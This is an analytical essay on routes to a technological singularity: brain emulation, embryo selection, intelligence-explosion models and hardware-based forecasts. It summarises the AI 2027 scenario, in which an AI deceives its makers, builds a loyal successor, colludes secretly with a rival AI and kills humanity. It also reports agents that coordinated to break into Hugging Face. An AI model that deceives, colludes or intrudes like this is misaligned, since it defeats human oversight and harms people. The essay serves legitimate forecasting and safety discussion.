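Bostrom listed several possible advantages of emulation over AI, including that a copy would inherit human motives and that people would better understand what it could do. How much a copy inherits depends on how faithful it is. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Most people who hear the argument about inherited motives instead imagine a copy of a carefully chosen volunteer. The LessWrong essay adds that small errors in the learning rules could change a copy's personality and emotions over time, much as long-term drug use can change a person's.

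The first objection is that partial knowledge of the brain would produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a copy of anyone, an example of spillover between routes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving all the problems would be wonderful but solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be bad. Each partial success gives AI developers something they can use, but only a complete copy has human motives. Researchers will also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which tends to find a component that works rather than the one humans have. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less like one.

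In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the emulation researchers Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg reply that emulation doesn't have to advance AI, because people might copy a brain without understanding the algorithms it uses. The LessWrong essay estimates that 100 million dollars spent on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That is reassuring about small programmes at today's stage, but less so about programmes that get most of the way to emulation, which the objection is mainly about. Koene and Sandberg's reply is stronger for mapping than for modelling, and even the essay that opposes emulation allows that mapping connections might be helpful on balance.

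Another objection is that copying emulated workers could push wages far below what a human needs to live on. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that, because software is cheap to copy, somebody profits by making another copy as long as an emulated worker earns more than the rent on the computer it runs on. In a competitive market, this continues until wages fall to the level of that rent.

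At that point even a small gain in productivity decides who survives, and Shulman thinks the biggest gains go to copies that don't mind being deleted. A firm could save a worker's state at its most alert moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which Shulman thinks could multiply output several times over. Copies that resist deletion would lose their jobs to copies that accept it, and the market would fill with what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Shulman imagines an attack that would completely destroy a rival power but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. A superorganism could regard such losses as routine and replace them. The motives that copies inherit from humans would then be only a starting point, and competition would select against even the wish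 to stay alive, which is one of the most basic of those motives.

Shulman also saw benefits, since groups of copies with known and stable values could inspect one another's territory and enforce a treaty against dangerous technology. The same powers could also support a permanent totalitarian state. The economist Robin Hanson is less alarmed by the competition. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations that doubles every month or so, in which most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people and earn little more than it costs to run them. His reply to Shulman's paper, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as extra support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a single mind will soon rule the world, a view Hanson had debated with him. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that Hanson's emulations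 might all live in a few giant cities, where a few bombs could kill them all.

How suddenly this competition would begin depends on the price of computing. The LessWrong essay estimates that one copy running at natural speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. This figure is rough, because an AI model wrote most of the appendices behind it. If each chip rents for 2 dollars an hour, a copy on 20,000 chips would cost 40,000 dollars an hour. That cost would have to fall a thousandfold, or halve about ten times, before the copy could undercut a person who earns 40 dollars an hour. On the essay's figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 copies.

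This supports the main conclusion of *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, cheap hardware will already exist, and the first successful copy could quickly become millions. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought much would depend on computer security. If thieves can easily steal processing time, emulation is more likely to upset the balance between states. Publishing the technology openly would make it safer if the computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they aren't.

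The last objection is that somebody would still build AI after emulation. Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argued that emulation is not a stable end point, though it might help people create safe AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything humans can.) The world would face the risk of both transitions, and Bostrom thought this counted heavily against aiming for emulation first. An argument in favour is that copies running a thousand times faster than people could do a thousand years of thinking about AI safety in one calendar year. But the first copies would more likely run at natural speed or below, for the same reason that they would be expensive.

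AGI may well arrive before anyone emulates a human. The LessWrong essay forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It estimates that even with a superintelligence's help, emulating a human would take about another year, because chemical preparation and animal tests can't be sped up much. If so, emulation would come too late to change how the singularity begins.

### Biological enhancement

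The most direct way to raise human intelligence biologically is to choose among embryos. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several, and a genetic test gives each one a score from the many small genetic differences linked to intelligence. The expected gain from choosing the highest score is

gain = z × s × r

Here z is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average, s is the spread of genetic potential between embryos of the same parents (about 7.5 IQ points in the figures Bostrom used), and r is the accuracy of the score, where 1 means perfect.

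| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |

Choosing among 100 embryos instead of 10 adds much less than improving the test would. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores of the time. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for embryo tests that included IQ predictions, and that Herasight charged up to $50,000. Such IQ gains might matter to a family, or to a country if millions of parents used the tests, but they don't produce a superhuman mind.

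Larger gains need several rounds of selection, and each round takes a human generation. A child selected in 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate at 27, in 2054. If that person had a selected child at 28, the child would finish a doctorate at the same age in 2082. If computing costs halved every two years, they would halve 28 times between 2026 and 2082, the time needed for these two rounds of selection.

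Bostrom discussed a way to breed successive generations without waiting for each to grow up, in which scientists grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos and use them to make the next embryos. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 130 IQ points, and would take five years if each round took six months. Even if the method had worked perfectly in 2026, the first children would have been born around 2032 and finished their doctorates around 2059. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but by 2025 no human child had been born from such an egg.

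In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the best-known case for enhancing people first. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, and suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent. In their view, today's researchers are nowhere near knowing how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and a failed attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. They hope more intelligent people would see in advance that a plan won't work, whereas present researchers would talk themselves into it.

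The dates above are the most serious difficulty. If the enhancement starts with embryos, the halt has to last until the 2050s or later, and Vinge thought that even frightened governments couldn't hold back such a profitable technology. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no drug, implant or gene therapy yet comes close to the enhancement the plan requires. Another objection is that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better motives. Enhanced people could use their talents to build AI sooner, or become the elite that Vinge feared.

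Researchers might also learn more about safety by experimenting on AI systems below human level, as Goertzel proposed, than by waiting for people with enhanced intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from a system too weak to overpower its makers may not apply to one that can. If they are right, experiments on weak systems cannot replace better judgement, and the case for enhancement still holds. But it depends on a halt of several decades, which nobody has shown how to enforce.

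Even a successful biological enhancement programme might not keep intelligence biological for long. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers suggested that people who want to keep up with machines might replace parts of the brain gradually or scan it into a computer. Scanning would lead from biological enhancement back to emulation.

### What AI researchers expected

For its undated survey *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, Emerj, a firm that writes about AI, asked 32 researchers with doctorates, almost all of them in AI, how they thought the singularity would come about. They answered in their own words, and Emerj sorted the answers into groups. AI developing general reasoning ability was the route expected by 43 per cent, while 24 per cent expected AI to spread gradually into everything. Another 19 per cent, or five people, expected humans and machines to merge. Some of them thought a merger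 would be easier and safer than building a separate machine that understood human values. Their dates ranged from before 2035 to the end of the century.

The survey is weak evidence about which route is likely, though it shows that some AI researchers took a human route seriously. The smaller percentages seem to leave out several of the 32 answers, because five people are 19 per cent of about 26. One person's answer changes such a percentage by about 4 points. The groups also overlap, since a machine with general reasoning ability could arrive gradually, and Emerj suspected that neuroscientists would have answered differently. No group consisted of biological enhancement alone. The only answer for brain emulation came from Hanson, and Emerj's summary puts his date after 2100.

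## Routes through machine intelligence

Most of the AI researchers Emerj asked expected the singularity to come from machines. In Good's account, one machine designs a better one, but today programmers write AI software, engineers design the chips, and factories make them, all in different places. AI could speed up any of this work, and which parts it speeds up may determine how suddenly a singularity begins and who controls it.

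### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a feedback loop for each kind of work. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.) In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other non-hardware parts of AI, and the better AI then improves them further. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, though adjusting a finished model takes much less time.

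In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Factories then need many months to adopt a new technology and produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

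Each feedback loop would keep running when the next one started, so the three kinds of intelligence explosion build on one another. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to take over chip production as well.

| Explosion | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
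|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Many months, to get new chips out of existing factories | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10^23 times, or 10^32 using all the sun's energy |

They call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation or war. The last column shows effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. For software, they assume that training the first AI as good as a top human takes 10^29 calculations, while a human brain needs about 10^24 to learn what it knows. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10^5-fold gain, and they guess that a further 10^7-fold gain is possible.

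These figures are less dramatic than they sound. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, a trillionfold gain in effective compute equals about four jumps the size of the one between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a range of 10^6 to 10^16 for software, which it equates with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. That much progress in a few months would be extraordinary, but it might not produce a godlike AI.

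The three explosions would also put different people in charge. A company that already owns enough chips could carry out a software explosion alone. Most of those chips are in the United States, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that it would probably start there and that one country, or even one company, could pull far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would need the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would give those countries some influence. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and builders, so it would spread power most widely.

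Spreading power among countries doesn't necessarily make a good outcome more likely. The same authors suspect that a full-stack explosion might favour authoritarian countries, which can often build faster. It would also spread power among the owners of mines and factories rather than workers, whose jobs robots would have taken.

### The condition for acceleration

Automating AI research speeds up progress at first, but progress may slow afterwards. Better AI does more research, but each improvement takes more research than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. Progress accelerates if the amount of research done grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

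Let A be the level of software and R the total amount of research so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much of it in a day, so that dR/dt = kA. Then

dA/dt = r R^(r − 1) × kA = rk A^(2 − 1/r)

because R = A^(1/r). Growth is hyperbolic when the power of A is above 1, which happens when r is above 1.

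The same result follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Power of A | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain |
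|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times | 29 months | 78 months | 210 months |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 times | 16 months | 7 months | 3.4 months |

When r is 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 29 months, which is 6/(1 − 0.794). When r is 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and software still becomes a thousand times better in about 26 years. A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion could therefore still change the world, though people would have much longer to adjust.

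### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90 per cent range lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it is 1.07 to 3.21.

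In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that, after full automation and with no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about 17 months. Their co-authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

They used a more general equation, in which doubling the research workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The averages they took from Ho and Whitfill give λ as 1.4, so doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times faster. That seems too high. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts λ at 1 or less in the same equation, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes longer, about 23 months, but that is still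 very fast.

A larger problem is that nobody has measured r well. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Ho and Whitfill also gathered figures for OpenAI's staff, computing and software progress from 2022 to 2025, which give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. The evidence makes an explosion plausible but is consistent with an r above or below 1.

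### Computing power and other bottlenecks

AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. A million AI systems doing this research might therefore spend most of their time waiting to use them, and an intelligence explosion that relied on software alone would stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing and labour can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. They measured this response as an elasticity, where a value above 1 means that labour and computing are good substitutes and a value near 0 means that neither is much use without the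 other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. But the largest models have grown, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

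Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because the only ratio they had came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the things they needed to measure for the second estimate.

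A computing bottleneck could also exist and still let research speed up greatly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an economist's formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is about 0.83. If the two carry equal weight, unlimited AI labour speeds up research by at most 32 times. A year's progress would then take about 11 days, until better ideas became too hard to find. Ho and Whitfill find a stricter limit with a different formula, in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research output. This cuts their estimates of r to a third, putting them all below 1.

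Ord describes another brake, which he calls generation time. The equation for dA/dt assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately, but many improvements help only after the next model is trained. If training always takes some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and a finite gain in each can't add up to infinity. In the example with r at 1.5, the fifth doubling would take 2.4 months, less time than today's training runs take. After that, either training would have to get faster or each new model would have to bring more than one doubling.

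Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could shrink the delay to almost nothing. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI replaced human researchers, then settle into a fast exponential and finally level off. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he took the possibility seriously. His argument rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but still allows for a few years of growth fast enough to overwhelm human institutions.

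### Walsh's objections

The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised related doubts before anyone had such estimates. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

One of his reasons was diminishing returns. Like Chalmers, he pointed out that a machine whose gains keep halving can improve forever and still level off. The research on r partly answers this objection, because it accounts for ideas getting harder to find and examines whether AI labour can outpace that difficulty. But an equation like A = R^r has no ceiling, whatever the value of r. Ord points out that this comes from the equation's simple form, and that more flexible equations easily level off. An estimate of r describes past progress, so it can't rule out a later ceiling.

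Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving the way one learns. In 2016, he could say that people had made every advance in deep learning (the use of large neural networks). That is no longer true. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. But a 1 per cent gain is small, and nobody has yet shown that such gains can lead to further gains without human help.

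Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. The reply is that the loops start when AI can do the work of its designers, who are human. Walsh anticipated this and objected that it assumes humans are clever enough to build such an AI. AI does a growing share of AI research, which makes this assumption more plausible than it was in 2016, but it won't be certain until AI does all of the work.

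His argument that speed isn't intelligence, adapted from Vinge's remark about a dog, is still a good one. Most models of the software loop treat better software as a larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-quality AI cost no more to run than today's AI. But Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. The models of the loop therefore depend heavily on how good each copy is, and don't explain how AI reaches that quality.

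Walsh's remaining arguments are that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level, and that some problems are too hard even with enormous computing power. If solving a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more pieces. Such limits would restrict a superintelligence, but humans face them too, so they don't prevent machines from overtaking people. Forethought guesses that software could become 10^7 times as efficient as the brain, which suggests that the ceiling is distant, but this is a measure of efficiency, not intelligence.

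Many of Walsh's colleagues share his caution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. The paper itself treats hyperbolic growth in software as plausible and advises preparing for it.

### Sudden and gradual takeoff

Forethought describes three ways the loops could combine. In a gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough on their own, so progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as robots build more factories. In a bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then stalls until industry catches up. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI quickly transforms chip production. Forethought thinks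 the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays, have had too little attention.

A gradual takeoff gives more warning, because weaker systems are likely to misbehave while people can still limit the damage. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on security tests coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators could study the incident before anyone built much stronger systems. But in the example with r at 1.5, the third tenfold improvement takes 3.4 months, so by the end of a review that long, the system it examined would be far behind the latest one. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

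Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. Chan and colleagues compare a virus with a vaccine. AI could speed up the design of both, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into each patient. Computer security is less one-sided, since AI can find a flaw and write the repair at similar speeds. AI could also help with safety research, but if humans no longer understand the work, they have to trust the system they are trying to check, and a flawed system could pass its aims on to its successors.

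The balance of power depends on speed because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage as progress accelerates. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. If r is 1 and software doubles every six months, the leader's software is always about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. If r is 1.5, that ratio grows from 1.6 after four months to 5.7 after two years and 25 after 27 months. The widening gap supports Forethought's fear of concentrated power, provided the rival can't copy or steal the leader's work. It also gives the rival a reason to act early, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

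A gradual takeoff would keep more rivals in the race, which isn't always safer. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. The extra time from a gradual takeoff helps only if people use it to fix problems, and competition may push them to use it to develop AI faster instead.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, turns these considerations into a story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI model to help build the next. By the autumn of 2027, a model called Agent-4 has made AI research about 50 times faster than humans alone could. This exceeds the limit of 32 in the formula with equal weights for labour and computing, so the story depends on a weaker computing bottleneck than that formula implies.

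The company's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working toward its own goals, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do, with China only a few months behind. The story then splits into two versions.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, not humans. The successor is so useful and persuasive that the government gives it more and more authority, including over factories that build robots. It then makes a secret deal with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart, and both governments mistake the deal for a peace agreement. Once the machines no longer need people, they kill them with biological weapons.

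In the slowdown ending, the committee isolates the copies of Agent-4 from one another, brings in outside researchers and confirms that the model has been deceiving them. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models that reason in plain English, so that people can check their thinking. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors to preserve its lead. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, but it does what its makers want. Most people become rich, though a small committee holds an alarming amount of power.

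The two endings begin with the same machines, built in the same way, and differ because of a decision people make during the takeoff. This fits the view that one route can lead to very different outcomes. The slowdown works partly because the company notices the deception in time and has a few months to spare. With a smaller lead or more skillful deception, the same decision might not have been enough. The story can't show how likely either ending is, and its authors did not present the slowdown as a plan to follow.

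### How a slow takeoff could also end badly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a disaster without a sudden takeoff or an AI plotting against its makers. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, the institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

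Each step could seem sensible at the time. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have. Its employees pay less tax, so the government comes to depend on AI companies for revenue and listens to them more than to voters. People increasingly get their news and entertainment from AI, which affects what they ask of politicians. People normally use politics to restrain companies, and money or protest to influence politics, but these methods weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could eventually lose control for good, and perhaps the means to feed themselves.

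Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and several such governments are notably unresponsive to their people. Norway became rich from oil but stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that laws and habits formed before the money arrives can survive it, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

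People who own the machines could live on the profits, but only while governments protect their property, and a government that no longer needs its people may tax that property away or let others take it. Even if AI advisers loyal to their users warned them of the danger, each company would still be under pressure to automate before its rivals do, just as knowing about overfishing doesn't stop each boat from taking more fish. Governments could still agree on limits, and a slow takeoff gives them years to do so.

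The argument weakens the case for choosing a slow route merely because it is slow. A sudden takeoff might be an obvious emergency, whereas gradual disempowerment may never produce a single event that makes people act. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for their scenario, and its early steps would also occur if everything went well. A better sign of trouble would be governments becoming less responsive to voters as taxes on wages supply less of their revenue. Researchers could start measuring this long before any machine surpasses humans.

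## Dates from hardware trends and personal judgement

None of these routes implies a date. Forecasters have usually chosen one by calculating when computers would match the human brain, by relying on their own judgement, or by combining the two. Both methods have produced dates in the 2020s, but some are for the arrival of powerful computers rather than a singularity.

### Where the range 2020 to 2030 came from

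Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, wrote that supporters of the technological singularity had placed it between 2020 and 2030, but neither of the two works he cited supports that range. He disagreed with the supporters because his model showed the production of digital data levelling off.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* puts human-level AI in 2029 but the Singularity itself in 2045. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

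The other is the Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study for the US Congress. It lists four generations of nanotechnology products, taken from the nanotechnology official Mihail Roco. Each generation lasts five years, and the last ends in 2020. The study adds "a possible fifth" under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". So 2020 is just the year Roco's schedule ends, and the heading gives no end date. The introduction mentions futurists who expect life to become radically different around the middle of the century, which fits Kurzweil's 2045 much better than the 2020s. The study also claims that every exponential curve eventually reaches almost infinite growth, which confuses exponential growth with hyperbolic growth.

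According to the House Science Committee, Kurzweil told a congressional hearing that the 2020s would bring a "golden age" of nanotechnology, but that is not a forecast of a singularity.

Makarenko could have made a better case for 2020 to 2030 from two writers he did not cite, though their dates fit that range only in part. Vinge's range runs from 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* gave 2021, in a passage that Papworth quotes on a blog, but *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) aimed for 2010 or sooner. The range 2020 to 2030 is best read as a loose summary of dates for several events.

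### Hardware, human-level AI and the Singularity

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave separate dates for hardware and intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap computers to be as powerful as a brain in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2050 as the date by which robots with that much computing power would start to rival human intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also gave separate dates for hardware and superintelligence.

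Summaries often confuse dates for hardware with dates for AI or the Singularity. In 2007, the writer Kevin Kelly listed 2004 as Bostrom's date for the Singularity, but it was Bostrom's earliest date for the hardware. The *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 as dates Kurzweil gave in 2001. In his essay, Kurzweil expected 1,000 dollars to buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049, and one cent to buy the power of all human brains in 2059.

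In the table, a dash means that the forecast gives no date for that event.

| Forecaster and year | Human-level hardware | Human-level AI | Superintelligence or Singularity | Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | – | – | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not within the twentieth century | Judgement | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | – | – | Greater-than-human intelligence; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend and judgement | Open until the end of 2030 |
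| Yudkowsky, essay begun in 1996 | 2021 | – | Within about four years of human-level AI | Hardware trend | 2021 passed without a Singularity |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | – | – | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target for his own project | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s, for about $1,000 | By 2050, in the later article | – | Hardware trend | Speed roughly reached, memory not; 2050 open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004–2008 or 2015–2024, in the largest supercomputers | – | By 2033 | Hardware trend and a guess about neuroscience | Hardware dates met; 2033 open |
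| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2023, for $1,000 (from 2001) | 2029 | 2045 | Trends in hardware and other technology | Hardware date missed; others open |
| Goertzel | – | – | 2020–2100 | Judgement | Open |

### Counting doublings

The hardware-parity method needs three numbers. B is how many calculations a brain performs per second, M is how many a current computer performs, and T is the time in which computing power doubles. If the growth continues, then

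date of parity = current year + T × log₂(B/M)

where log₂(B/M) is the number of doublings that closes the gap.

Vinge reported a range of estimates for the gap in computing power between computers and the human brain, from a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of a brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of 10 billion.

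A factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings, and a factor of 10 billion is about 33. At one doubling every 18 months, those take 15 and 50 years, so counting from 1992, parity comes in 2007 or 2042. The date also depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Gap of three orders of magnitude | Gap of ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2002 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2007 | 2042 |
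| 24 months | 2012 | 2058 |

Most of the participants agreed with Moravec's earlier estimate that parity was 10 to 40 years away, which meant 2002 to 2032. Vinge didn't show how he derived his own range of 2005 to 2030 from the hardware trend, but the two ranges are close.

For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the formula puts parity in 2042, but Vinge thought the Singularity might then never happen. Improving hardware further would require automating its design, and he thought that without this, progress would level off in the early 2000s. The formula leaves out this possibility because it extends the trend for as long as necessary.

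### Estimating the power of a brain

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

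Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power when it analysed moves. The two were nearly equal in skill, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody had measured it, so the chess comparison is weak evidence for his estimate.

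Bostrom got a higher estimate by counting signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper limit and Moravec's figure as the lower one. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about 6 doublings short of the lower figure and 16 short of the upper one. With doubling times of 12 to 18 months, he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

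The later range depended on growth that Bostrom was reluctant to assume. He took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months, and thought it was useful for prediction for only about 15 years, or until 2012. His upper limit was also uncertain. In a 2005 postscript, he calculated that simulating a whole brain in as much detail as the Blue Brain project planned for a small piece of one would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 200 times his upper limit. At 18 months per doubling, that would add more than 11 years.

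Moravec's estimates also rose over time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his own forecasts had changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | About 20 years later |
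| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Most of the delay in Moravec's date came from his changing view of how much anyone would pay for the hardware. At 18 months per doubling, reducing the budget from a few billion dollars to 1,000 dollars adds more than 30 years. His estimate of the brain's power rose only a hundredfold, which adds about 10.

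### Software, data and money

People could build a computer as fast as the brain without knowing how to program it to think like one. Moravec recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, hardware trends would be little help in predicting when AI would arrive.

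Bostrom tried to include software in his forecast. He suggested that researchers could copy the brain's learning methods, and made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscience would discover enough about them in about 15 years, by 2012. His case for superintelligence by 2033 therefore relied on this guess as well as on a more certain calculation about hardware. In 2008, he added that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 per cent likely. He had meant only to set out the case for it.

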